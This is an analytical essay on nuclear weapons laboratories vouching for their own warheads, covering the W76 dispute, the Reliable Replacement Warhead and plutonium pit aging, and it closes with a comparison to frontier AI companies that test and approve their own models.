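According to a university spokesman, Batzel's position was that Woodruff could say what he liked as a scientist, but only the director could speak for the laboratory. In practice this gave Teller and Wood more freedom than Woodruff had, even though he ran the program. They could write to anyone as individuals, but Woodruff wanted to correct them as the responsible manager, which required Batzel's consent. Today's rule that the secretaries must forward the directors' assessment letters unaltered would not have helped him, because his own director never forwarded his letters.

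Outside review came too late to make up for the missing letters. GAO reported on the measurements two and a half years after Teller first wrote to Keyworth, and on the letters two years after that. By then Reagan and Gorbachev's 1986 summit had collapsed over SDI. It is hard to say whether the laser claims contributed. Keyworth had written in 1985 that the administration was deliberately playing down the laser's place in SDI, which suggests the laser's influence was limited.

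An American Physical Society panel spent 18 months studying laser and particle-beam weapons. According to Cohen's *Classified SDI Report Revised for Publication*, the Defense Department at first refused to let the panel publish, and the panel revised its text. The study appeared in April 1987. *The APS Report Weathers Its Critics*, in The Scientist, reported the panel's judgment that at least another decade of research was needed to learn whether such weapons were feasible. Wood was one of only two scientists to challenge the study on technical grounds.

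Teller and Wood kept their access to the White House. Heppenheimer (1989) reports in *New Director Shifts Balance Of Power At Livermore Lab* that in July 1988 they and Livermore's new director, John Nuckolls, briefed Reagan on Brilliant Pebbles, Wood's next idea for missile defense. The X-ray laser was by then facing budget cuts, and the end of US nuclear testing in 1992 ruled out further full experiments. Nobody ever built the weapon, an outcome that fits Woodruff's forecast better than Teller's, although the program never received the money either man thought it needed.

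## The dispute over the W76 warhead

Los Alamos designed the W76 for the Navy's Trident submarine missiles, and production began in the late 1970s. The United States had about 3,030 of them in 2006, including 1,712 active ones, which made up nearly a third of the country's active warheads, according to Hafemeister's *How Much Warhead Reliability Is Enough for a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* (2007). By 2009 the W76 made up more than half of deployed US warheads, according to Physics Today's *Refurbishing US nuclear warheads is now behind schedule* (2009). A fault common to every W76 would therefore do more damage to the US deterrent than a similar fault in any other type. In 2005 a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos argued publicly that the W76 might have such a fault.

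### Two teams, one warhead

In March 1995 the Energy Department sent the Pentagon a new certification of the yields of its warheads. The department relied on the laboratory staff who had designed and tested each weapon to re-examine it, according to an official plan quoted in *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Research and Development under the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998), a paper by the environmental group NRDC. With nuclear testing over, the department was reconsidering that method.

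The "dual revalidation" of the W76, which began in 1996, was a much more demanding check. According to the National Academies, it used two teams, one from Los Alamos and Sandia's Albuquerque site and the other from Livermore and Sandia's California site. Each team studied the warhead's design, test history and inspection record in depth, and judged for itself whether the weapon met its military requirements. The revalidation was the first intensive review of a whole weapon since nuclear testing ended. The teams were less independent on the non-nuclear components, because both drew mainly on specialists in Albuquerque.

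The teams did the work in 1996 and 1997. They identified parts that needed changing in the W76's life extension program, although the Navy office in charge of the missiles had considerable influence over the final list. Little about the results is public, and outsiders don't know either team's estimate of the yield or whether the two estimates agreed.

The warhead remained certified. In *Testimony of John C. Browne* (1999), the director of Los Alamos told senators that his laboratory's weapons, including the W76, were safe and reliable and needed no nuclear test. He described a roundtable at which staff could challenge the data before he signed his letter. He also said he was much more confident in the stockpile than he would have been if budgets had kept falling as they were in 1993. That may well have been true, but it also supported the case for funding his laboratory.

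The laboratories did not repeat the dual revalidation on other warheads. They replaced it with smaller, less formal reviews, later including INWAP, that people considered less cumbersome. The objection to dual revalidation was reasonable, since at two years per warhead, reviewing seven types one after another would take fourteen years, and each review would tie up scarce designers at both laboratories. But an INWAP team examines the issues that the director specifies, whereas the W76 teams had to go through the entire weapon and so could find a fault that nobody had asked about.

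### Morse's charge

NNSA had itself criticized Los Alamos's work on the W76 before the dispute became public. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Background on the Quality of Nuclear Weapons Programs at LANL* quotes the agency's appraisal of the laboratory for fiscal 2003. Los Alamos had not given NNSA managers the measures it used to judge the primaries of the W76 and W88, and it admitted that work on similar measures for the second stages had been very slow. It had also postponed four non-nuclear explosive tests for the W76's life extension. The appraisers added that the need to reconcile the basis for certification with "known issues" continued to "temper" the conclusions about nuclear testing.

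The appraisal did not identify those issues or call the W76 faulty, and NNSA still rated the laboratory's mission work "excellent". But the appraisal suggests that the agency paying for the certification had incomplete information about how Los Alamos had reached it.

At a meeting in March 2004, weapons experts suggested that the W76 might be unreliable. John Fleck's report of this in the Albuquerque Journal led to one letter defending the warhead and another, by Richard Morse, criticizing it. A year later, William Broad of the New York Times described a "fierce debate" among experts inside and outside the government. Lewis (2005) summarized both reporters' accounts in *W-76, Nuclear Testing and the Reliable Replacement Warhead Program*.

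Morse, the former Los Alamos physicist at the center of Broad's article, argued that the designers had compromised the W76's reliability to fit many of the warheads on the Trident missiles. He and other critics with experience at the laboratory feared that the weapon might explode with far less than its intended yield, and accused Los Alamos of failing to face the problem. Supporters of a new warhead could also use doubts about the W76, and Lewis noted that the W76 seemed to feature prominently in the case for a replacement.

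Other critics were making a broader complaint about the weapons complex. In the Los Alamos Study Group's *Disarmament Group Calls for Greater Openness, Accountability at New Mexico Nuclear Labs* (2004), which did not mention the W76, activists including Greg Mello wrote that contractors and their employees had "no great incentive to bring forth major problems in their own work." Mello had earlier charged that the laboratories profited from exaggerated doubts. The two claims are compatible because vague worries about aging do not discredit a laboratory's own design.

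### The defense of the warhead

Los Alamos and NNSA stood by the W76. They formally responded with the same assessment they gave of every warhead type each year, that it was safe and reliable and did not need a nuclear test. The public could see from this that the director was confident, but it could not settle the argument with Morse, who disputed the judgment behind that confidence.

The Energy Department's records support the defenders more specifically. Hafemeister obtained a list of defects through a freedom-of-information request. It includes three defects in the nuclear parts of the W76, which the laboratories found one, four and six years after production began. All three were production faults, not design flaws. Two reduced the yield by an amount the list does not give, but none of the three led to a retrofit.

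The same list has five entries for the W88, another Los Alamos warhead for Trident missiles. All five were design flaws, and four required a retrofit or a major design change. So Los Alamos and the department evidently could record design flaws in a Los Alamos weapon. However, they found all of the W88's flaws within about three years of its first production in 1988, while the laboratory could still conduct nuclear tests. Also, any flaw that the laboratory denied would never have appeared on the list.

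Statistics do not help much either, because there were so few nuclear tests. Hafemeister calculated that even ten successes in ten tests would leave about a 30% chance that the true reliability was below 90%. (This is roughly right if every reliability from zero to 100% seemed equally likely before the tests. The exact figure is then 0.9 to the 11th power, or 31%.)

That calculation concerns failures that affect only some warheads, but Morse was describing a design flaw that every W76 would share. A few successful tests would be strong evidence against such a flaw, provided that the tested devices closely matched the warheads on the submarines and that the conditions were realistic. Anyone relying on the original nuclear tests therefore has to show that the match was close, while critics who think the W76 is badly flawed have to explain why those tests did not reveal the problem.

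Some outside scientists had seen classified evidence about the stockpile. Hafemeister reports that the National Academies panel behind the 2002 study repeatedly asked weapons designers, in secret briefings, whether they needed a nuclear test to resolve the problem under discussion, and that the designers always said no. The panel concluded that a properly focused stewardship program could maintain confidence in the existing warheads. This is only modest evidence in the W76's favor, because the panel was judging the whole stockpile, published its study before Morse's charge became public, and got these answers from the laboratories' own staff.

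Bob Peurifoy, a former Sandia vice president, also favored keeping the existing arsenal, including the W76. Arms Control Wonk's *WSJ On Reliable Replacement Warhead* (2005) printed a letter in which he challenged a newspaper reporter over claims about the proposed replacement.

Hafemeister also questioned how much a lower yield would matter. He estimated that one W88 has about a 90% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo. If the W88 delivered only a tenth of its yield, two would still have an 88% chance. The W76 has less margin against hardened silos because its yield is only about a fifth of the W88's. Sending a second warhead also helps less if both could fail for the same reason. If each warhead independently has a 50% chance of working, two give a 75% chance that at least one does. But if there is a 50% chance that a shared flaw disables them all, the second warhead adds nothing.

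### What an outsider can infer

Because of secrecy, Morse could describe the problem only in general terms, and Los Alamos could not publish the calculations that might have refuted him. Readers of the two letters in the Albuquerque Journal therefore had to choose between experts without seeing the technical evidence.

Morse's experience is a good reason to take him seriously, and he had no certification to defend. But former employees may not know about later calculations or experiments, and a person who has publicly attacked a warhead also has a reputation to protect. Los Alamos had current data but also an interest in showing that its most numerous warhead worked.

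Livermore's part in the dual revalidation is probably the best clue available to the public. Its scientists had access to the data and less reason than Los Alamos to protect the design. They may even have had reason to find fault with it. In 1995 the Navy asked the Energy Department to start work on possible replacements for the Trident warheads, and NRDC reported that two designs were in development by 1998. Los Alamos was working on one and Livermore apparently on the other.

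If Livermore's team had found a flaw that ruined the W76, it would have had good scientific and commercial reasons to insist on it. The warhead stayed certified and the government went ahead with refurbishing it, so an obvious, disastrous flaw is unlikely. This is weaker evidence against a subtle flaw, because Livermore had to rely on the test history that Los Alamos had produced, and both laboratories depended on public confidence in stewardship. Livermore may also have raised objections that remain secret.

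Several kinds of evidence could show whether Los Alamos was right or was defending a mistake:

| Evidence | Would support the certification | Would support the critics |
|---|---|---|
| Past nuclear tests of the W76 | Production warheads reached the intended yield under harsh conditions | Only prototypes did, or only under easy conditions |
| The two teams' reports from the 1990s | Livermore calculated a similar yield by its own methods | Livermore's figure was much lower, or borrowed the disputed assumptions |
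| Los Alamos's internal reply to the critics | New calculations that address their specific objection | A general appeal to past certifications |
| Later estimates of margin and uncertainty | Changes that follow new data | Uncertainty that shrinks after the criticism without new data |
| Non-nuclear experiments | Results that match predictions written in advance | Repeated adjustments to the model after the results are in |

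The details of all this evidence are secret, but the government could reveal some useful facts without describing the design, such as whether Los Alamos ever tested a production W76 and whether Livermore's team agreed with Los Alamos's yield estimate. Officials might reply that admitting a disagreement would encourage an adversary to doubt the deterrent. That concern is fair, but if officials withheld disagreements for that reason, the public would hear about the reviews only when they were reassuring.

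Two Los Alamos veterans, John Hopkins and David Sharp, warned that the scientific basis for trusting untested changes to warheads was eroding. Browne, who had vouched for the W76 as director, later replied in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability* that if they were correct, the country should not ignore them. He thought that after 25 years of stewardship it might be time to appoint an independent group to examine how much confidence the stockpile deserved. His suggestion carries some weight because such a group could have found fault with the system he once helped run.

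### The refurbished W76

The W76's life extension program cost about $200 million a year by 2009. In February of that year, NNSA announced that the Navy had accepted the first refurbished warhead into the stockpile. But no delivery had taken place, and the warhead was in pieces at the Pantex plant in Texas, an engineer there told the Los Angeles Times for its article *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters*. The article treated the delay as a sign that the government was losing technical expertise. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief who had also worked at Livermore, told the newspaper that he wouldn't say the deterrent had been affected at all.

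In Arms Control Wonk's *W76 Problems Seem Overblown* (2009), Jeffrey Lewis called the revelations embarrassing but thought the newspaper's larger point about stewardship was misleading. In a follow-up, *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP* (2009), he distinguished two problems. The delay at the time involved the system that arms and fires the warhead, which engineers can replace without a nuclear test. NNSA had earlier struggled to manufacture a classified material but had resolved that problem. Neither delay is strong evidence for or against Morse's charge.

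NNSA's mistaken announcement is more troubling than the delay. An engineer at Pantex could contradict the agency because the warhead was visibly in pieces, but nobody on the factory floor could have noticed if Los Alamos had overestimated the W76's yield.

On September 24, 2009, Sandia's director, Tom Hunter, signed the final development report for the refurbished version, the W76-1. Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, also signed the report and added a letter certifying the yield, according to Sandia Lab News (2009). The program dealt with aging parts and produced a new official judgment of the yield, but Los Alamos made that judgment about its own design, again without a nuclear test.

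The public does not know whether the engineers who refurbished the warhead corrected the feature Morse objected to. If they did not, his objection still applies to the W76-1, but correcting the feature would have moved the warhead further from the version that Los Alamos had tested. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reliable Replacement Warhead Program* reports that NNSA itself cited the risk of such changes to argue for new warheads. The agency argued that small changes during life extensions could gradually undermine confidence in the old ones and perhaps lead to a nuclear test.

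## The Reliable Replacement Warhead and the lifetime of plutonium

From 2004, the weapons laboratories argued that the government should start replacing its old warheads instead of repeatedly refurbishing them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads*, NNSA thought the small changes from each refurbishment would inevitably reduce confidence in the weapons over the long term. Supporters of replacement said a new design with wider margins would be easier to certify without a nuclear test.

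The laboratories that argued for the Reliable Replacement Warhead (RRW) program would also design the new warheads. At the same time, they were reporting every year that the existing warheads were sound. Most of their case for replacement was a forecast that nobody could check for decades, but scientists could measure one part of it, how plutonium ages.

### How a small program grew

The RRW began as an attempt to stop work on new kinds of weapons. Nelson's *If it Ain't Broke*, an article critical of the program, traces it to an Energy Department request for $9 million to study new warhead concepts. Representative David Hobson, who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for the department's budget, refused and put the money into a program to improve the reliability and longevity of existing weapons. He told the designers to stay within what past nuclear tests had validated.

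The laboratories expanded the idea almost immediately. The heads of their weapons programs endorsed an article by four weapons scientists who wanted to shift from refurbishing warheads to replacing them. An Energy Department advisory board then described the RRW as the first of "a family of warheads" for a stockpile that designers would keep modernizing. This fits the critics' suspicion that the laboratories wanted the work, but the laboratories would have done the same if they sincerely thought refurbishment would not work in the long run.

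The technical argument had some merit. Thomas D'Agostino of NNSA told Congress in 2006 that Cold War designers had sought the greatest yield for the least size and weight, as Physics Today reported, so a little deterioration might matter. Some old weapons are also hard to copy. Lewis, in *After the Reliable Replacement Warhead*, cited the B61 bomb, which has more than 6,000 parts from 570 suppliers. He thought rebuilding it to the original specifications was probably infeasible, and called the worry about accumulated changes "plausible if somewhat esoteric." However, most of those parts are outside the nuclear explosive package, so engineers can test any changes to them.

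To refute a forecast about 2040, critics had to show either that old warheads could be given more margin or that new ones would have problems of their own. They could not refute it by asking why warheads that were certified every year needed replacing.

They had decent evidence for both. JASON had suggested in 1995 that the laboratories could widen the margin of existing primaries by changing the boost gas or replacing it more often. It also warned them around that time against modifying tested weapons, even to improve them. Seymour Sack, who designed most of the primaries in the arsenal, saw no reason to change them. He was judging his own work, but he also knew it better than almost anyone.

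A new warhead would probably have new faults, as Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist and member of JASON, explained at a 2007 press briefing (Arms Control Association, *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, transcript, 2007). Complex machines tend to have many faults at first, then few, then more as they wear out. Drell said that the records of US warheads showed the early faults but no significant rise with age. Replacing a warhead would therefore mean giving up a design with few faults for one that still had its "birth defects."

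Wider margins also have drawbacks. Nelson pointed out that a designer can make a primary more reliable by adding plutonium, but the extra plutonium brings the primary closer to a critical mass and makes an accidental nuclear explosion more likely. A heavier or differently shaped warhead may also fly differently, so the military would have to test or redesign the vehicle that carries it.

The simplest way to give the designers more room would have been to accept a lower yield. Lewis found no evidence that NNSA seriously considered reducing the yield of the first replacement warhead, which was to succeed the W76, by more than a few percent. NNSA may not have felt free to do so, because the military sets the requirements. But one could have expected an agency concerned mainly with reliability to ask the military whether it would accept a lower yield.

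D'Agostino told senators that he would recommend an RRW only if the laboratories could certify it without a nuclear test, but he could not guarantee that it would never need one as it aged. The old warheads had no such guarantee either, but they had a long record of nuclear tests.

### How long a pit lasts

The strongest reason to replace warheads soon was that their plutonium was aging. A refurbishment can replace old explosives or wiring, but if it reuses the pit, it keeps the old plutonium. Radioactive decay gradually changes the metal by knocking atoms out of place and leaving behind helium and other elements.

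NNSA had assumed that pits would last 40 to 45 years, and Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Independent Review Confirms Plutonium Pits Last A Century* (2006) notes that the agency was planning for a capacity of 125 new pits a year. An American Physical Society panel had objected in 2004 that the short lifetime had no scientific basis. In Drell's example of how lifetime affects production, a country with 5,000 warheads that last 50 years must make 100 a year, while a country with 500 that last 100 years needs to make only five.

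Los Alamos and Livermore finished a five-year study of plutonium's lifetime in 2006, and JASON reviewed it. *Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the public version of that review, describes three kinds of evidence. The laboratories re-examined old nuclear tests that had used pits of different ages. They also compared new plutonium with naturally aged metal and with samples they had aged artificially by adding plutonium-238, which decays much faster than the usual isotope. Finally, they simulated a primary on computers, varying the plutonium's properties.

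They defined a pit's lifetime as the age at which the warhead's margin shrinks to the size of the uncertainty. In an invented example, a primary starts with a margin of 10 units and an uncertainty of 4, and aging removes 0.05 units of margin a year. If the laboratory knows that rate exactly, the margin reaches 4 after 120 years.

If the rate itself could be wrong by 0.05 units a year, the total uncertainty grows with time, and the answer depends on whether the physicists add the two uncertainties or combine them as independent errors. The last column gives the same calculation for a primary that starts with an uncertainty of 9.

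| Treatment of the aging rate | Lifetime if the initial uncertainty is 4 | Lifetime if the initial uncertainty is 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 120 years | 20 years |
| Uncertain, errors treated as independent | 84 years | 19 years |
| Uncertain, errors added | 60 years | 10 years |

Hemley and colleagues made the same point about real warheads, that different ways of handling errors give different lifetimes when the margin is small. A short lifetime of this kind is due more to the original design than to plutonium. A laboratory can also remedy it more cheaply than with a new pit by widening the margin in other ways, such as changing the boost gas.

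The evidence was mostly reassuring. Radioactive decay changes the plutonium's composition so slowly that this change alone would allow lifetimes of several hundred years or more. The scientists had feared that tiny holes would form in the metal and make it swell, as happens in some reactor materials, but they found no sign of this. Plutonium also repairs much of its own damage at room temperature.

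The largest gap in knowledge concerned plutonium's strength. Old plutonium was stronger than new plutonium in slow laboratory tests, but nobody knew whether it was also stronger at the speed and pressure of an implosion. JASON wrote that the laboratories had not yet accounted for effects that might be larger and act in the opposite direction.

JASON concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes above 100 years as far as plutonium was concerned, and that clear remedies existed for the rest. The laboratories' own figure was lower, with NNSA's announcement, quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006), giving minimum lifetimes of at least 85 years for the majority of pits in most weapons. The two figures are compatible because both are minimums, and each was about twice what NNSA had been assuming.

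### Was it a statement against interest?

The laboratories were promoting a replacement warhead, and their finding removed the most urgent reason for one. Raymond Jeanloz, a member of the JASON group, told Physics Today that plutonium aging had been a driving concern behind the RRW, a proposed pit factory and a broader plan to rebuild the weapons complex. A laboratory that only wanted a new warhead would have had a strong reason to find shorter lifetimes, and the table shows that it could have done so without inventing data.

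But the laboratories had other interests too. The stockpile stewardship program had paid for the research, and a clear answer showed that the program could produce results. JASON had also been examining the work since 2004. The laboratories would have had to defend an estimate biased toward short lifetimes to outside physicists with access to the classified data, so the finding is evidence for the value of that review as well as for the laboratories' honesty.

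JASON's members had no pit factory or warhead program to protect, but they relied on the laboratories' briefings and measurements, so their review was not a second study. NNSA commissioned and paid for the review only after Senator Jeff Bingaman, at the request of Nuclear Watch New Mexico, added a requirement for an independent review to a defense bill.

The agency whose plans JASON reviews is often its client, even when Congress orders the review. JASON has no standing budget from Congress for such reviews and works under contract to government agencies, including the Defense Department, NNSA and the intelligence agencies, as the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports* explains. NNSA also sponsored JASON's *Technical Considerations for the Evolving U.S. Nuclear-Weapons Stockpile* (2015).

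The finding changed the argument for the RRW more than it changed the program. NNSA's head, Linton Brooks, conceded that plutonium aging would not affect reliability for decades but said that other factors limited a warhead's life. In one announcement, NNSA listed some of these factors, including aging explosives and corrosion, and called refurbishment the key to replacing the affected parts. That was a weak argument for a new warhead, since refurbishment was the policy the RRW was meant to replace. Officials increasingly stressed safety and protection against terrorists instead, and Nelson remarked that they had "changed their language."

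### Fetter's charge

In April 2007, William Matthews of Defense News quoted Steve Fetter, the dean of the University of Maryland's public policy school, in *U.S. Doesn’t Need Replacement Nuke, Opponents Say*. Fetter called the Reliable Replacement Warhead "a program by the weapons labs for the weapons labs" and added, "It's a self-licking ice cream cone." A blog about Los Alamos reprinted the story.

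Fetter had made the remark on April 19, at the same briefing as Drell. The Arms Control Association, which opposed the program, hosted the briefing, and Fetter sat on its board. The transcript shows that he was answering a question from George Lobsenz of the Energy Daily, who asked the speakers to suppose that the official reasons were not the real ones and to give their best insight, "maybe even speculation," about other motives.

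Fetter answered that he kept thinking of a phrase from the Strategic Defense Initiative days, "self-licking ice cream cone," which he explained as a program that benefits only the people who run it. He said he thought the RRW "mainly" benefited the laboratories and that its value to national security was very hard to see. He added that this might be harsher than Drell would like.

Matthews kept "mainly" but reversed the order of the two sentences and left out the question and "I think." His version is fair to Fetter's opinion but makes a guess about motives sound like a finding. He similarly dropped a condition from a remark by Daryl Kimball, the association's director. In the transcript, Kimball called new warheads a solution in search of a problem if careful refurbishment could keep the old ones reliable indefinitely.

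Drell was milder. When Lobsenz asked whether the program was totally self-serving, he said it was for some people, but that the laboratories "are not monoliths" and people there held many different opinions. He thought it was worth finding out whether a new design could be safer and last longer without testing, but objected to committing money before anyone knew. Drell had helped write JASON's review of pit lifetimes, so he knew the technical evidence at least as well as Fetter did.

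Fetter's stronger evidence for his charge came from briefings he had attended. He said that NNSA officials there stressed the need to exercise their ability to design and build weapons, a reason they did not emphasize in public. Physics Today had reported in February that the Nuclear Weapons Council was leaning toward combining the two laboratories' competing designs, which would have avoided the question of what to do with the designers at a losing laboratory. If the council had cared only about the warhead, it would presumably have chosen the better design.

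In March, however, the government picked Livermore's design outright. Drell said the judges had found that past nuclear tests supported it more firmly than the Los Alamos design, and a government worried about certification ought to choose on that basis. Preserving design skills can also be a legitimate national purpose, even though it provides jobs. The difficulty for NNSA was that Congress had agreed to pay for reliability, and would have had to judge a training program for designers on different grounds.

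### Congress ends the program

The administration requested $88.8 million for NNSA's work on the RRW in fiscal 2008, plus $30 million for the Defense Department. A panel of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, led by the former Livermore director Bruce Tarter, reported in April 2007 that both refurbishing and replacing the warheads carried risks. NNSA (2007) welcomed the study as consistent with its plans to go ahead with the RRW.

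In July the secretaries of defense, energy and state sent Congress a four-page report defending the program. Important lawmakers attacked the report, according to Boese in *Lawmakers Knock New Warhead Report*, and the program lost another budget vote. Representative Pete Visclosky complained that the administration had no strategy explaining what the weapons were for or how many it needed.

JASON examined the winning design in 2007. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution* reports that past nuclear tests had covered all the design's nuclear components, but that JASON's public summary contained many hints of unsolved problems. Lewis writes that independent reviewers could not assure Congress that NNSA could certify the warhead without a test. This damaged the program, because its main technical promise was easier certification.

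Congress gave the RRW no money for fiscal 2008, and the next year it refused even $10 million to develop the design further and document past work. It told NNSA to use a research campaign, separate from any new warhead, to study the certification problems JASON had raised. Barack Obama had said as a candidate that he would not authorize new nuclear weapons, and the program did not return under that name.

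Reviewers outside the laboratories had twice weakened the case for the RRW, once over plutonium and once over certification. Congress also had doubts about the program's cost and strategy, so the reviewers were not solely responsible for ending it. But without the pit study, members would have had to weigh those doubts against a warning that the plutonium was wearing out.

### JASON and the three directors

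The argument about accumulated changes continued after the RRW ended. JASON addressed it in a study of life extension programs dated September 9, 2009, included in the Los Alamos Study Group's *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents*. JASON found no evidence that aging and refurbishment had so far made the deployed warheads riskier to certify. It expected that methods like those already in use could extend the warheads' lives for decades without a loss of confidence. The Arms Control Association reported the study in *Scientists See Stockpile Lasting for Decades*.

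Until then, refurbishment had not altered the primaries, so the good record came from the kind of work least likely to cause problems. JASON's forecast applied to further work of that kind. Defense Secretary Robert Gates, the most prominent supporter of replacement warheads, was more pessimistic about the long term.

Representative Michael Turner, a Republican who specialized in nuclear weapons, asked the laboratory directors what they thought of the study. In early 2010 Michael Anastasio of Los Alamos, George Miller of Livermore and Tom Hunter of Sandia each sent him a letter. They objected that JASON's public summary made the task ahead sound easier than it was, but they did not claim that the current warheads were failing. They wanted to remain free to use replacement designs as well as refurbishment.

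JASON and the laboratory directors were considering the same warheads and much of the same data, most of which came from the laboratories. JASON emphasized that the changes accumulated so far had done no detectable harm. The directors emphasized what past refurbishments could not show, such as whether the next ones would need larger changes. Readers might conclude from JASON's summary that new designs were unnecessary, or from the directors' letters that they would be needed before long, but neither conclusion follows from the evidence of past refurbishments.

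The directors would have to certify future warheads, so they had good reason to want more options. But those options would also bring their laboratories design work, and their doubts were about events nobody could yet observe. Miller's 1987 warning about the loss of designers' judgment was a similar forecast. JASON's reassurance is somewhat more credible because its members gained nothing from it, although they would not be held responsible if a warhead failed.

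### Pits and the factories to make them

In 2012 Livermore announced that its artificially aged plutonium was still stable at an equivalent age of 150 years, according to the Los Alamos Study Group (2012). Bruce Goodwin, who ran Livermore's weapons program, said he was "extremely pleased." Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2022) quotes him as saying the results were good for the stockpile and for avoiding the cost of making new pits.

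A Los Alamos spokesman, however, told Arms Control Today that the results reaffirmed the decision to pursue a "limited manufacturing capability" there. Livermore had no pit factory at stake, while Los Alamos was proposing to spend $800 million on a plan to make 20 to 30 pits a year. The two laboratories' statements are compatible, since a country may want some capacity to make pits even if it has no immediate use for them. But each laboratory drew the policy conclusion that least threatened its own interests.

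In 2018 the government adopted a plan to make at least 80 pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Senate appropriators had meanwhile directed NNSA to have JASON assess the aging research again. The task was too large for JASON to finish in one summer, so NNSA and the committee's staff agreed that JASON would write a short letter first.

JASON completed that letter in November 2019, and NNSA (2020) sent it to Congress. JASON saw no impending problem in the stockpile but thought the laboratories had not given aging research enough priority since 2006. It also warned that their computer models might not be valid for very old pits. It urged the government to re-establish pit production "as expeditiously as possible," because some pits would be 80 years old by the time the facilities and expertise were rebuilt.

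JASON's advice helped NNSA. The letter did not withdraw the 100-year estimate or provide a new one, so it supports producing pits as insurance more than as a response to a known fault. NNSA also assumed part of the answer when it asked what could be done about aging "in addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability." This wording left JASON little reason to examine whether the country needed the capability or how large it should be.

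Congress ordered the fuller study in an appropriations act for fiscal 2024. JASON's public summary of it, *Plutonium Aging*, is dated March 25, 2026. JASON reported that some effects of aging had begun to appear in tests after 2010, in both naturally and artificially aged plutonium. But it also reported that the metal was "aging slowly" and that the changes did not cast doubt on the weapons' present performance.

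NNSA was slow to release these findings. In July 2026 it gave the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of its pit plans, a copy of the unclassified summary with all the findings redacted (Union of Concerned Scientists, *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores*, 2026). It released the summary's text on August 7 but continued to withhold the full report (Liang, *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, 2026). NNSA had paid for an independent opinion and could also delay its publication. It even redacted advice in its own favor, since JASON again recommended building the capacity to make pits in case aging caused problems later.

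Both sides could therefore quote the summary. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Unredacted Congressional Study Undermines NNSA Rationale for Nuclear Core Production* (2026), the group's scientist Dylan Spaulding says that aging poses no risk to the existing stockpile and that the new pits are really for new warheads. The introduction to *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund 2026) describes aging as a problem that elite scientists say does not exist. JASON was more cautious: it had seen real changes from aging, vouched only for present performance, and expected updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030.

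Even if pits last 100 years, there is an argument for starting to replace them soon. At 80 pits a year, replacing the pits in 4,000 warheads (a round figure) would take 50 years. If full production began in 2035, the last of the old pits would be at least 96 years old when they were replaced. The argument weakens quickly if the country keeps fewer warheads or if pits last 150 years, and it gives no reason to rush to meet a date in this decade.

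JASON's next assessments should arrive well before the Savannah River plant opens, in time for Congress to adjust the plant's size. The Arms Control Association's *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* cites a GAO estimate that the plant will cost over $22 billion and may not be complete until September 2035. Liang reports that NNSA has since used $25 billion as a placeholder. JASON asked for rigorous outside review of any new statistical analysis before officials use it for major decisions, especially analysis of old data that was not collected to study aging. That review matters more now than it did in 2006 because Los Alamos has far more money at stake in pit production.

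### Certifying the W87-1 and W93

NNSA is again developing new warheads. Livermore is designing the W87-1 for the Air Force's next land-based missile, and Los Alamos is designing the W93 for the Navy's submarines. NNSA intends to certify both without explosive tests, by keeping their nuclear parts close to designs the laboratories tested before 1992. The W87-1 is based on the existing W87 but will have newly made pits.

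The laboratories can compare their computer models with the results of old tests of the parent design. They can also set off the high explosive around a harmless substitute for plutonium, or around real plutonium in an arrangement that cannot sustain a chain reaction. The remaining steps are the usual QMU, review by the other design laboratory and certification by the director.

Hobson's subcommittee imposed much the same condition on the RRW, and JASON still found problems to overcome in a design whose nuclear components had all been tested. A tested parent design is good evidence about the basic physics, but weaker evidence about a warhead whose pits come from a new factory and whose other parts may use new materials. The designers who must now judge the differences have little or no test experience, as Miller and his colleagues feared in 1987.

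The laboratories do have one relevant success. Lewis reports that by 2007 they had shown that pits cast in molds perform as well as pits made by the older method of working the metal into shape, which allowed Los Alamos to supply new W88 pits. The laboratories reached this conclusion themselves, without exploding a cast pit.

Much of the trouble in recent warhead programs has come from ordinary engineering. GAO reported in December 2024 that only 12 of 37 tracked technologies for the B61-12 bomb had met NNSA's minimum readiness standard when development began, and only 5 of 42 for the W80-4 cruise missile warhead. Immature technologies are more likely to lead to delays and higher costs than to a warhead that fails, because engineers can usually test such parts before the warhead enters service.

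The most useful new evidence about the explosive package may come from a machine in Nevada that will take X-ray images of plutonium in the last stages of an implosion. JASON wants the laboratories to start those experiments before fiscal 2030 if possible, and by 2035 at the latest. If the designers write down their predictions first, the images could prove those predictions wrong, which agreement between computer models cannot do.

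## AI developers that test and vouch for their own models

The military sets the requirements for a warhead, and a weapons laboratory judges whether its own design meets them. Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems, do both. They write the rules on how dangerous a model may become, test their own models against those rules and decide whether to sell the models.

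### From thresholds to release

Each company publishes a safety framework that lists thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company promises when a model crosses one. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. When a model is nearly ready, the company's staff choose or build tests, run them and judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. The company publishes the results in a system card, and its executives decide whether to release the model.

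The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described in *Claude Opus 4.6* how Anthropic tested and approved a model it released in February 2026. One team tested the model for dangerous abilities, and a second team criticized its conclusions. The results then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the decision. The second team does much the same job as a weapons laboratory's red team, though its members presumably all work for Anthropic.

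At each step, a company could make its model look safer or more powerful than it is:

| Step | To make the model look safe | To make the model look powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Write the thresholds | Set them so high that few models reach them | Set them low enough to announce a new level of danger |
| Choose the tests | Pick dangerous tasks that the model does badly | Pick benchmarks on which the model does well |
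| Run the tests | Give the model little help | Give it the best software and several attempts |
| Judge the results | Treat a doubtful result as below the threshold | Treat a high score as a breakthrough |
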